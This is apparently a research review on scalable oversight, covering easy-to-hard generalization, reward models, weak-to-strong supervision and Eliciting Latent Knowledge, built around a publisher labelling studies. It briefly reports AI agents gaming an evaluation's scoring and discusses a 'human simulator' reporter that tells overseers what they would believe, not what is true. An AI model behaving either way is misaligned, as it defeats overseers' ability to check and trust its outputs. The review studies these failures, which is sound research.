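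Better evidence comes from training without outside labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) had a model label a dataset and then fine-tuned it on those labels. The algorithm starts with a few random labels, then keeps adding and revising labels in search of a set where the model can predict each label from the others and no labels contradict each other. Two labels would contradict each other if, for example, they marked different answers to the same sum as correct. For judging solutions to GSM8K problems and spotting common misconceptions, this worked as well as training on the correct labels. The labels contained no information from outside the model, so the model must already have had the ability.

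The method also worked where people were poor judges. When the task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written, people were right 60% of the time, while models that used the algorithm's labels reached 80%, the same as with correct labels. Wen and colleagues then designed a task on which they expected the method to fail, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. A model cannot infer this arbitrary preference, and the method did no better than guessing. So training can draw out only concepts that the model already has and connects with the task.

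The strength of the model matters too. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe only on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probe ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one 87% of the time. With the 8B model, it did so 67% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Number comparisons contain no information about malicious code, so the larger model's success is further evidence that training draws out knowledge the model already has. But the probe doesn't always pick out truth. When Canavan and colleagues added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a GSM8K problem, accuracy fell by more than ten points for most of the methods they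 tested.

Contamination could make drawing out look more effective than it is. If a model's pre-training data included the test questions and their answers, training on easy examples might only prompt it to recall those answers. SGR would be high, but the model would have no such answers to recall for a new study that arrives at the publisher. Hase and colleagues couldn't rule this out for any of their four datasets, and Kordi and colleagues had the same problem. Comparing easy with hard training doesn't remove it, because both could prompt the same recall. The arithmetic and logic puzzles of Mordig and colleagues largely avoid contamination, and fine-tuning on their easier levels sometimes failed. That is consistent with contamination having inflated earlier results, but the puzzles also require longer reasoning than most exam questions, so we can't tell from them how large the inflation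 was.

If training on easy cases draws out what a model already knows, the publisher's 800 easy cases can help with the other 200 only to the extent that the model knows the statistics they require. A stronger model would raise that limit, but another thousand easy labels probably would not.

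## Do reward models and reinforcement learning carry easy training further than imitation does?

The experiments on exam questions mostly used imitation, in which a model learns from questions paired with good answers to produce similar answers. An overseer with labels for easy cases can also use them to train a reward model, which can then score answers to hard cases that nobody has labelled. This approach goes further than imitation if skill at judging answers transfers from easy cases to hard ones better than skill at producing them.

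Mazes illustrate why learning to evaluate solutions might generalize further than learning to produce them. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) argues that a model trained to solve small mazes may fail on larger ones, while a model trained to check whether a path is correct transfers more easily. A larger maze has many more routes to search, but checking a given path still only requires confirming that each step goes through an opening and that the last one reaches the exit.

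On some tasks, judging an answer is as hard as giving it. This is true if the publisher's model answers only "sound" or "not sound". A reward model could have an advantage only if the publisher's model also wrote out its reasoning in steps that the reward model could check one at a time.

### A reward model trained on easy mathematics

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested the idea on MATH, whose competition problems come in five levels of difficulty. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. Correct answers exist at every level, so the levels only simulate the limits of an overseer. The method has three steps:

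1. Fine-tune a language model on worked solutions to the easy problems. This is imitation, and the result is the baseline.
2. Train a reward model on the easy problems to judge whether each step of a solution is correct, whether the final answer is correct, or both.
3. Use the reward model on hard problems, either to choose among the first model's solutions or as the reward for training it further.

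The experiments used Llemma, a family of mathematical language models, with 7 or 34 billion parameters. The worked solutions came from one of two datasets, PRM800K and MetaMath. People had labelled the individual steps in PRM800K, while an automatic procedure produced the step labels used with MetaMath.

Models that imitated solutions to easy problems already did nearly as well as models that imitated solutions from all levels. The gap on the whole test was largest for the larger model trained on MetaMath, which scored 32.2% after easy training and 35.4% after training on all levels. On the hard problems alone, the smaller model did slightly better after easy training (14.9%) than after training on all levels (13.7%). The main problem was low accuracy on hard problems, whichever solutions the model had imitated.

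Choosing among many solutions helped more. Majority voting, a common method that doesn't use a reward model, samples many solutions and picks the most frequent final answer. Weighted voting instead picks the answer whose solutions have the highest total score from the reward model. One level 5 problem asks for the length of a hallway that a robot crosses in 90 seconds, given that it takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre. In one set of samples, 139 solutions gave 36 metres, typically by dividing 90 by 2.5 and ignoring the units, and 99 gave the correct answer of 10 metres. The scores added up to 11.3 for 36 metres and 23.7 for 10 metres, so weighted voting chose the right answer. Each solution's score was the product of its step scores, so a single bad step was enough to make it low.

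With 1,024 solutions per problem, the larger model and its reward model, which was trained on easy problems, solved 52.5% of the whole test. Majority voting over 256 solutions had reached at most 46.4%, even when the model had learned to imitate solutions from all levels. The larger number of samples may explain part of the difference, but Sun and colleagues also found that weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, by more on the harder levels. The reward models transferred best in algebra and precalculus, and worst in counting and probability.

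They also found that reward models trained only on whether the final answer was right agreed more closely with the step-by-step reward models than with the final-answer labels. These models had apparently learned to recognize correct steps. This may help explain why judging transfers to harder problems, since hard solutions often use the same kinds of step as easy ones, only more of them.

The method also worked on programming problems. The 34-billion-parameter model trained only on introductory problems fully solved 6.0% of interview-level problems in a single attempt, and 10.7% when a reward model picked the best of 16 attempts.

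### Smaller gains from reinforcement learning

The main algorithm for further training was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard form of reinforcement learning. The table gives the smaller model's accuracy on easy and hard test problems. In every row, the model had first been trained to imitate solutions to easy problems from one of the two datasets.

| Training after imitation | PRM800K: easy / hard | MetaMath: easy / hard |
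|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% / 12.2% | 44.1% / 14.9% |
| PPO on easy problems, with correct final answers | 42.0% / 14.1% | 50.8% / 15.3% |
| PPO on all problems, with the easy-trained reward model and final answers for easy problems only | 45.4% / 14.9% | 53.8% / 16.0% |
| PPO on all problems, with correct final answers for all | 42.0% / 10.7% | 50.8% / 13.4% |

The best model got 34.0% of the whole test right, slightly more than the previous best result from reinforcement learning on all levels (33.0%), but most of the improvement was on easy problems. Of the test's roughly 260 hard problems, the full method solved about seven more than imitation with PRM800K and about three more with MetaMath. It solved about two more than PPO on easy problems alone with either dataset, which could easily be chance.

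Another algorithm, iterative direct preference optimization, gave less consistent results. It used the reward model to help select pairs of better and worse solutions for training. Starting from MetaMath and training only on easy problems, it also reached 16.0% on hard ones. When Sun and colleagues added hard problems to the training, with the easy-trained reward model judging the solutions, accuracy on hard problems fell to 10.7%, lower than imitation achieved.

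The experiments also used information about hard problems that an overseer might not have. Sun and colleagues kept the version of each model that was most accurate on 500 validation problems from all five levels. An overseer with labels only for easy cases would have to choose by accuracy on those cases, and might keep a version that does worse on hard ones.

### Do verifiers keep working on harder problems?

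*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) compares two verifiers, or models that check answers. The first was trained on easy and medium geometry problems, and the second on hard ones as well. On a hard test, majority voting got 42.9% right. Weighted voting with the first verifier raised this to 46.2%, and with the second to 53.4%. Training on easy and medium problems therefore achieved 3.3 of the 10.5 points gained when hard problems were included, or 31%. This is well below most of the SGR figures that Hase and colleagues found for imitation on exam questions. A verifier with over four times as many parameters but no training on the task reached 47.3%. The first verifier's result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that verifiers can also depend heavily on training with hard problems.

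*Hard2Verify* (2025) tests verifiers on leading models' solutions to very difficult, mostly open-ended mathematics problems. Weaker verifiers couldn't find the mistakes and marked nearly every step as correct. A reward model that does this can't help to choose among solutions, because it gives all of them high scores.

A more capable model is not always a better verifier. *Variation in Verification* (2025) finds that on problems of medium difficulty, models that are better at solving problems are also better at verifying solutions. On the hardest problems, verification performance is about the same regardless of solving ability. No verifier solved these problems in more than 60% of attempts, so all of them may have been below the skill level at which solving ability starts to improve verification.

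Success on one task is also weak evidence about another. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images and learn from a verifier's judgements of their answers. On MathVista, a mathematics benchmark, this training raised one model's accuracy on new questions from 65.0% to 73.0%. On MMMU, a benchmark covering many subjects, accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 points on the questions used for training but fell by 1.4 points on new ones. Someone who checked only the training questions would have concluded that the verifier was working well.

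### Why reinforcement learning has its own best training mix

Even if every problem has a reliable check, the best training mix for reinforcement learning is rarely the deployment mix. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model attempts each problem several times and earns a reward of 1 for each correct attempt and 0 for the rest. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average is 1/8. The successful attempt is 7/8 above it, so training makes that answer more likely, and the others are 1/8 below it, so training makes them slightly less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

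Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others. The chance that eight attempts give a mixed result is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This is about 99% when p is 0.5, 57% when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 15% when p is 0.02 or 0.98. The most useful problems are those at the edge of the model's ability, whatever the deployment mix. With imitation, the model can learn from a worked solution even if it would never have solved the problem itself.

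Suppose the publisher's model is right 98% of the time on each of the 800 easy cases and half the time on each of the 200 hard ones, and all the labels are correct. In one pass through the 1,000 cases, the model gives both right and wrong answers on about 119 easy cases and 198 hard ones. Hard cases make up a fifth of the deployment mix but over 60% of the groups from which the model learns.

The best mix of problems also changes during training. As the model improves, problems it once solved half the time become too easy to be useful, and problems it almost never solved become useful. Making more attempts per problem widens the range of useful difficulty. With 64 attempts, a problem that the model solves 2% of the time produces both successes and failures 73% of the time. This may be why Panaganti and colleagues gained about as much from varying the number of attempts as from reweighting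 problems.

It may also explain the last row of the table above, where the model did worse on hard problems after PPO on all levels than after PPO on easy problems alone, even though it had correct answers for all of them. PPO doesn't compare attempts within a group in the same way, but a model trained with it also learns little about solving a problem if every attempt fails. After imitation, the models solved only 12% to 15% of the hard test problems, so failures must have been very common.

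### Which problems are the most useful in practice?

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, used GRPO to train language models on a tenth of the available problems. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the model solved it before training. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, training on the hardest tenth raised the accuracy of three models by 34 to 39 percentage points, compared with 3 to 15 points for the easiest tenth.

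Training on a random tenth of the problems, which is matched training, raised it by 29 to 36 points. The hardest problems therefore beat a matched sample by 1 to 5 points, much less than they beat the easiest ones. The margin over a random sample was larger on a puzzle about tracking swapped objects, at 4 to 15 points, but the training sets for that task contained only about a dozen problems.

The frequency of mixed results seems to explain much of this. For the smallest model on GSM8K, attempts at the hardest problems gave mixed results in 34% of training steps, compared with 4% for the easiest. Llama 3.1 8B started out much weaker on GSM8K, so even its easiest problems gave mixed results 21% of the time. Its gains were much closer together, at 40 points for the hardest tenth, 39 for a random tenth and 37 for the easiest.

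Pikus and colleagues also claim that training on the hardest problems was the only training that meaningfully improved results on AIME 2025, a much harder mathematics competition. That test had 15 problems. After training on the hardest problems, the model solved six of them in at least one of eight attempts, compared with five before training, and one extra problem is not enough to support the claim.

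Their results fit the formula only because the model could sometimes solve even the hardest GSM8K problems. If it could never have solved the hardest tenth, it would have learned nothing from them. Pikus and colleagues describe a method by Yifan Sun and others that keeps selecting moderately difficult problems as the model improves, and reaches a given accuracy 25% to 65% faster than ordinary GRPO. The two approaches probably select similar problems when the model is strong and the dataset is fairly easy.

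In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. They trained them in five simulated environments, including a web shop, a household and a crafting game. They classed tasks as easy or hard by how often the larger model succeeded at them before training. Training on hard tasks gave better overall results than training on easy ones in six of the ten combinations of model and environment, and better results on hard tests in eight.

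But easy training came close to hard training. By the SGR formula, it achieved 64% to 94% of hard training's gain on hard tests for the larger model, and 81% to 118% for the smaller one. In the web shop, the larger model's score on hard tasks rose from 17.4% to 77.5% after training only on easy ones. Some of this improvement probably came from learning how to operate the shop, which easy tasks can teach as well as hard ones.

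Transfer to other environments was much weaker. Training raised scores by 15 to 79 points in the training environment, but the average change in the other four ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* reports a similar contrast in a planning task, where the model works out the shortest time to finish a set of steps when some can happen in parallel. Easy-to-hard transfer mostly worked there, but training on plans written as graphs or code did not reliably help with the same plans written in ordinary language. Easy cases may therefore need to resemble the hard ones in form. The publisher's cases have this resemblance because they are all accounts of studies.

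### Does the order matter?

Xi and colleagues also tested curriculum learning. Training on easy tasks before hard ones gave better overall results than the reverse order in nine of their ten combinations, but always by less than four points. It gave better results than mixing easy and hard tasks in seven. Easy-then-hard training is a reasonable default, but it was the best of all the options they tried in only five combinations.

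Training on easy tasks first might help because it makes mixed results on hard tasks more likely. If it raises the model's success rate on a hard task from 2% to 20%, the chance of a mixed result rises from 15% to 83%, according to the formula for mixed results. Hard tasks that would have been nearly useless for training at the start then become some of the most useful.

Order had a much larger effect in the planning experiments of *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, where the test problems were in ordinary language. A small Qwen model trained first on graphs and then on ordinary language reached 78.2%. The same amount of training on ordinary language alone gave 69.8%, and the reverse order gave 43.1%. The reverse order probably did so badly partly because it ended with graphs, which the test didn't use.

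A first stage can also hurt performance. When the model started with computer code instead of graphs, it reached 38.2%, compared with 53.8% when it skipped the first stage. The model quickly learned to solve the graph problems but made slow progress on the code, so it had learned little that it could use in the second stage. A first stage of easy cases is likely to help only if the model masters it and the hard cases require the same skill.

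### Training without noise

A training environment can also be easier because it is more predictable. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) compare this to learning tennis indoors before playing in the wind. They built small versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout and added noise to what happens after each move, so that a ghost, for example, might occasionally jump to a position it could not normally reach. They trained some agents with the noise and others without it, then tested both groups in the noisy game.

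In several of the 60 game variants, the agents trained without noise scored higher. The same happened with more meaningful changes to the game, such as when agents trained against randomly moving ghosts faced ghosts that could teleport. This is probably partly because noise makes it harder to tell a good move from a lucky one, so an agent with only 1,000 practice games learns more without it. Clean labels have a similar advantage over noisy ones, although the noise here did not come from an overseer's mistakes.

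Agents trained without noise did as well as or better than agents trained in the test conditions when both had tried mostly the same moves in the same situations, but they tended to do worse when their experiences differed more. Bono and colleagues compare the second case to a tennis player who has never faced a smash in practice. Their main experiments used simple methods that store a value for every move in every situation, which is impossible for a language model, so the result shows that the effect can occur but not how to train a language model.

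*DRED* (2024) reports the same kind of failure in larger video games. It tests a method that adapts how often an agent practises each level. In 3 of 16 games, the method did no better on new levels than practising all levels equally often. In one of these, Miner, the uneven practice stopped the agent from improving further on new levels, even with more training levels.

### When hard cases have no automatic check

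Most of this evidence comes from tasks where a computer can check the hard cases too. Pikus and colleagues compared final answers with an answer key, and Xi and colleagues used environments that reported whether the agent had succeeded. Without such a check, an overseer can't calculate the model's success rate on hard cases, so they can't tell which are at the edge of its ability. They could instead use disagreement between the model's attempts, but this only measures consistency, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

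Selecting cases for mixed results can also amplify an overseer's errors. Suppose the publisher rewards answers that match the editor's labels, including the 60 wrong ones, and the model's success rates are the same as before. The model gives the true answer half the time on those 60 cases, so nearly all of them produce mixed results and train the model towards the editor's mistakes. These cases are 6% of the total but about 19% of the groups the model learns from. A reward model trained only on the easy cases avoids these wrong labels, though it may still have learned to reward something other than the truth.

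Difficulty selection is safest on cases that are hard for the model but easy for the overseer to check. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) trains models on computer-generated integration problems, which can be very hard to solve but are easy to check by differentiating the proposed answer. The method counts a problem as hard if a model solves it in at most 30% of attempts. The trained models also improved on tests outside integration, including graduate-level science questions. For the publisher, the equivalent would be studies with flaws that the model often misses but the editor can confirm. If the model already gets 98% of the 800 easy cases right, those cases may contain few such studies.

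## Is it better to label hard cases badly or easy cases well?

An overseer who can't get trustworthy labels for enough hard cases can label them anyway, which keeps the training set close to deployment but adds label errors. The alternative is to label easy cases accurately and rely on the model generalizing to hard ones, although the training set is then further from deployment.

### How much is a noisy label worth?

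Suppose an overseer labels studies as sound (+1) or unsound (−1), and each label is flipped at random with probability e. A model is learning how strongly some feature of a study, such as a small sample, goes with the label "sound". The flips multiply the average label among studies with that feature by 1 − 2e, because a share 1 − e of the labels keep their sign and a share e reverse it. The random scatter in an average of n labels stays at about 1/√n, so n noisy labels show the association about as clearly as (1 − 2e)²n clean ones. Each noisy label is therefore worth about 0.64 of a clean one at an error rate of 10%, 0.36 at 20% and nothing at 50%.

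Now suppose the error rate is 10% on easy cases and 20% on hard ones, and easy labels cost half as much. A fixed budget buys twice as many easy labels, and each carries about 1.8 times as much usable signal (0.64/0.36), for a total of about 3.6 times as much. Easy labels are the better purchase if each one teaches the model more than 28% of what an equally accurate hard label would teach it about hard cases.

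The loss in transfer can also put a ceiling on accuracy on hard cases, however many easy labels the overseer buys. This happens when hard cases require something that never appears in easy ones. Random errors in hard labels slow learning but don't impose a ceiling. So if the errors are random, easy labels are most likely to be the better choice when the budget is small, and a large enough budget may favour hard labels.

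This calculation doesn't hold when errors are systematic, because the average error rate is then a poor guide to how much the labels are worth. If five people label a case independently and each is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. If all five make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time. The publisher's editor mislabels 30% of hard cases, which would make each hard label worth 0.16 of a clean one if the errors were random. But suppose, as before, that all 60 errors fall among 80 studies with impressive-looking methods. The editor is wrong on 75% of those, so 1 − 2e is −0.5 and the labels favour the wrong answer on average. The labels on the other 120 hard cases are as good as clean ones.

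### Easy labels that are cheaper or cleaner

Hase and colleagues tested the effects of cost and noise separately, using linear probes on Llama-2 70B. In the cost experiment, they trained probes on between 10 and 320 questions and assumed that labeling a hard question costs twice as much as labeling an easy one, so they compared, for example, 40 easy questions with 20 hard ones. At equal cost, the probes trained on easy questions did better on hard questions more often than not.

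In the noise experiment, they assumed that overseers mislabel hard questions twice as often as easy ones. They trained probes on either high-school (easy) or college (hard) questions from MMLU and tested them on college questions. Probes trained on easy data did better when at least 10% of the easy labels, and therefore at least 20% of the hard labels, were wrong.

An overseer who faces both disadvantages has a stronger reason to choose easy labels than either experiment alone gives. However, the training sets were small, which is the condition that most favours easy labels. The formula above also doesn't fit MMLU exactly, because random errors on a four-option question are spread over three wrong answers and do less damage than flips. On the other hand, errors added at a fixed rate are more like random mistakes than systematic ones, so an overseer's real labels for hard cases could do worse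 than the experimental labels did.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

The opposite strategy is to label the hard cases as well as possible and hope that the model will see past the mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, simulated this at OpenAI with a small model in the role of the human overseer:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then use it to label new cases.
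2. Fine-tune a large model on the small model's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the best it could have done.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model).

If the three accuracies are 75%, 60% and 90%, PGR is 15/30, or 50%. It is 0% if the large model only matches its supervisor and 100% if the weak labels work as well as correct ones.

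SGR, the measure for easy training, instead uses the strong model's accuracy before any training on the task as its zero point. Hase and colleagues argue that this difference matters when an untrained strong model already beats a trained weak one, as it did in their experiments. Suppose the large model in the example could get 80% right with only a simple prompt. Training on weak labels would then have lowered its accuracy by five points, but PGR would still be 50%. A high PGR therefore does not by itself show that the weak labels were worth collecting.

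The 2023 experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered over half of the gap. In chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. The results were worst in reward modelling, where students predicted which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer and usually recovered about 10% of the gap. This is discouraging because, of the three kinds of task, reward modelling is the closest to what overseers need.

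Burns and colleagues got much better results on the language tasks by adding a confidence loss. This loss trains the student towards a mix of the weak label and its own current answer, with up to three-quarters of the weight on the latter. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. A method like this can help only where the student's own answers are better than the labels.

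### Which mistakes does a strong model see past?

Much depends on whether the student can reproduce its supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues trained linear probes as students on two sets of equally accurate labels. The students became much more accurate than their labels when the errors were random flips, but hardly improved on them when the errors came from a simpler probe that they could imitate perfectly.

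They also tried an extreme version in which every question included a sentence giving the weak label as someone's opinion, which made the label trivial to copy. Average PGR fell from about 20% to zero with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss.

In the main experiments, larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller ones did, but this may not hold for human supervisors. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes, whereas nothing in GPT-4's pre-training taught it to predict a small model's mistakes. So the editor's blind spot could be easy to imitate.

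When the student was much larger than its supervisor, training on weak labels often raised its accuracy at first, then lowered it before the student had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by 15 points on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels, which the overseer in this scenario doesn't have.

In the same paper, Burns and colleagues also trained models only on easy cases with correct labels, with mixed results. Models trained on easy chess puzzles improved on the test as a whole, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as they had without training, or slightly worse. On language tasks, where GPT-4 estimated the difficulty of each question, preliminary results favoured easy training. Accuracy on hard questions rose faster with model size than it did under weak supervision. The researchers caution that noise in the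 difficulty estimates may have made easy training look better than it was.

An overseer could also keep only the labels they are most sure of. Burns and colleagues simulated this by training on the 5% to 20% of cases in each class where the weak supervisor was most confident. This filtering helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping when accuracy reached around 70% to 80%. So moderately noisy labels can be worth keeping, at least when a small model made the errors.

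### Weak supervision since 2023

The original experiments trained and tested the supervisor on the same kind of data it labelled. A human overseer who labels hard cases is often working outside their expertise, as the publisher's editor is with statistics. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, simulated this by training weak models on ordinary photographs and having them label corrupted ones. For 11 of 19 types of corruption, the strong model trained on those labels performed worse than its weak supervisor.

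RAVEN, the proposed remedy, uses several weak models and learns how much weight to give each one while the strong model trains. It starts with easy cases, where all the weak models agree, and then moves on to the rest. RAVEN improved on the best alternative by 55% on images, 57% on text classification and 33% on preference data. The strong model usually ended up giving the most weight to the most accurate weak model, although it had no correct labels to compare them with. The weak models differed mostly in their random starting points, which makes their mistakes more varied than those of several editors with the same training. If all the weak models make the same mistake on a case, RAVEN counts that case as easy.

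Another approach, label refinement, tries to improve the weak labels before training on them. The strong model sees some weakly labelled examples, infers what task they illustrate, and writes new labels itself. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, analysed this under the assumption that a model holds several possible concepts of a task and uses the examples to infer which one applies. If the examples leave it 90% sure of the intended concept, a tenth of the new labels come from other concepts, however large the refined dataset is. They proved that both refinement and direct training on weak labels keep some error even with unlimited data. Another procedure would remove this error in theory, but they considered that procedure impractical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

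*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which gives bounds on the strong model's error, also traces the main limits to the quality of the weak model and to excessive training on its labels. *DC-W2S* (2026) tries to reduce such errors in biological reasoning by selecting the most valuable subsets of the noisy labels.

PGR rose sharply in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two of the company's researchers spent seven days refining the most promising known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat dataset, using a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters as the student and a model with half a billion as its teacher. A team of Claude agents then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that there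 were nine agents and, in its headline, that the gains vanished in production.

An evaluation server scored the agents' attempts, and calculating PGR requires correct labels. An overseer can't search for a method this way on cases nobody can label. They would have to develop it on other cases and hope it transfers, which is again a form of mismatched training. Anthropic also reports in its technical account that the agents gamed the scoring in unexpected ways, and concludes that the bottleneck is now designing good evaluations.

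### Can an overseer tell whether weak labels will help?

Label accuracy alone is not enough to determine whether it is better to label hard cases badly or easy cases well. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows this for students whose predictions depend linearly on their labels. Such a student inherits only the errors it can represent, so it may learn more from an inaccurate supervisor than from an accurate one if it filters out most of the inaccurate supervisor's errors.

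In one of their examples, the inputs, the weak labels and the trained student are identical in two possible worlds, and only the correct answers differ. The student's average squared error is higher than its supervisor's in one world (4.25 against 3.25) and lower in the other (8.25 against 11.25). No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the worlds, so any method of deciding whether the weak labels helped is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

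Correct labels for some of the cases resolve this. When the task is to choose between supervisors, the number of correct labels needed depends on how many differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation. This theory doesn't cover full fine-tuning of a language model, where the labels' effect is not linear. Still, it suggests that even a few correct labels for hard cases can be valuable, because they show how far the weak labels can be trusted.

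### Splitting the budget

An overseer who can afford some good labels can combine them with weak ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B first on weak labels from a model with half a billion parameters, then on correct ones. They priced correct labels at $1 each and weak labels at 10 cents. The table gives the best accuracy they reached at each budget, averaged over three datasets of yes-or-no questions.

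| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | All |
| $65 | 70% | All |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | None |

Buying only weak labels was best on a very small budget, which would buy too few correct labels to train on. A mixture was best on a medium budget, and only correct labels on a large one. At $257, nine in ten labels were weak, but since they cost a tenth as much, the overseer would spend roughly half the money on each kind. Weak labels teach the model what the task is, and once the model has mostly learned that, extra money is better spent on correct labels.

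Stronger models needed fewer correct labels. On MMLU questions, 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out what Llama 3 8B knew, while 256 brought out most of what Llama 3 70B knew. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten examples, the fewest OpenAI's fine-tuning service allowed. This weakens the case for buying many bad labels for today's much more capable models, provided they already know the answers.

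The publisher could therefore do better by adding a few dozen hard cases labelled by a statistician to the 800 easy cases than by adding all 200 labelled by the editor. The experiments don't test this directly, because the weak and correct labels covered the same mix of cases and the weak labels came from a small model. Mallen and Belrose mention easy-to-hard generalization as a way to extend their work. They also assume that correct labels can be bought, which may be impossible for the hardest cases.

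### Experts who can only rule answers out

Even when no one can give the right answer to a hard case, a specialist may be able to reject a wrong one. For example, a cardiologist may know that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes using such judgements. For each question, the overseer picks one of the possible answers at random and asks the specialist responsible for it whether it is correct. A "no" rules out only that answer.

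These labels are enough to estimate an AI system's accuracy. If q is the share of questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out answer, its estimated accuracy is

(K − 1)q − (K − 2).

Suppose there are four options and the system is right 70% of the time. When it is wrong, it picks the ruled-out answer a third of the time, or on 10% of all questions. Then q is 0.9, and the formula gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

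Each such label carries less information than an ordinary one, so it takes 1 + (K − 2)/A of them to match the precision of one ordinary label, where K is the number of classes and A is the system's accuracy. That is about four in this example, but about 65 on a task of assigning Japanese financial reports to 16 industries, where the system was right only 22% of the time. Combining the two kinds of label reduced the standard deviation of the accuracy estimate from 0.96 to 0.73 percentage points on a set of medical abstracts.

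Yin and colleagues then used the estimate as the score in an automatic search for better ways to organize language models into agents. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on graduate-level science questions, multiple-choice mathematics and the medical abstracts. But the researchers generated the rejections from known correct answers instead of asking specialists, so the results don't show how reliably experts can rule answers out.

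The method must choose the specialist at random. If experts volunteered only the rejections they found obvious, the system would probably avoid those answers too, and the formula would overestimate its accuracy. The method also needs at least three options to add anything, since ruling out one of two answers is the same as giving the other. The publisher would have to ask which of several flaws, if any, a study has, instead of whether a claim is sound. A chemist could then rule out contaminated samples without being able to judge the statistics.

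## Do easy cases teach the intended behaviour, or one that merely agrees with it there?

Even with perfect labels, easy cases can fail to determine which behaviour a model learns. The publisher wants true answers, but a model that gives whatever answer the editor would approve does just as well on the easy cases. The table shows how many labels each behaviour contradicts in four possible training sets. Two of the sets add 100 cases that the editor would get wrong but whose true answers the publisher knows from another source, such as a statistician's reanalysis.

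| Training set | Intended behaviour | Overseer-copying behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Matched mix (1,000 cases) | 60 | 0 |
| Easy cases only (800) | 0 | 0 |
| Easy cases and the extra cases (900) | 0 | 100 |
| Matched mix and the extra cases (1,100) | 60 | 100 |

Matched training favours copying, because only copying fits the editor's 60 wrong labels. Both behaviours fit the easy cases equally well, so when the model trains on those alone, its inductive biases determine which behaviour it learns. Dropping the hard cases therefore removes the labels that favour copying but adds no evidence for the intended behaviour. The extra cases do add such evidence, though it is less clear if the 60 wrong labels stay in the training set.

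A few extra cases might be enough. Suppose a learner chooses between only these two behaviours and treats each label as 99% likely to match the right one. Easy labels fit both behaviours, so another 10,000 of them would leave the odds unchanged. Each label that fits only the intended behaviour multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.99/0.01, or 99. If the learner initially favoured copying by 1,000 to 1, two such labels would change the odds to nearly 10 to 1 in favour of the intended behaviour.

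But a neural network can learn many other behaviours. It might give true answers about the kinds of flaw that appear in the extra cases and copy the editor on everything else. That behaviour also fits all 900 labels in the third training set.

### Translating what a model knows or simulating a person

Several later experiments build on a version of this argument in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Some sequences might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere. The owners therefore train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is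 the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal representations.

The owners can label only the scenarios they fully understand, so they train the reporter on those and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones. Two very different reporters would give the same answers in every scenario that people understand. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents about the room into human terms, while the human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. If people mislabel even one training scenario, the human simulator fits the labels better because it copies the mistake. When a thief fools the camera in a way that no person could detect, the translator reports the theft, but the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

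Christiano and colleagues initially find it plausible that training on easy cases would produce the translator. But they reject a training strategy as soon as they can describe one coherent case in which it fails, because they want strategies that keep working on systems far more capable than people. They therefore show that training on easy cases could produce the wrong reporter, but don't estimate how likely that is.

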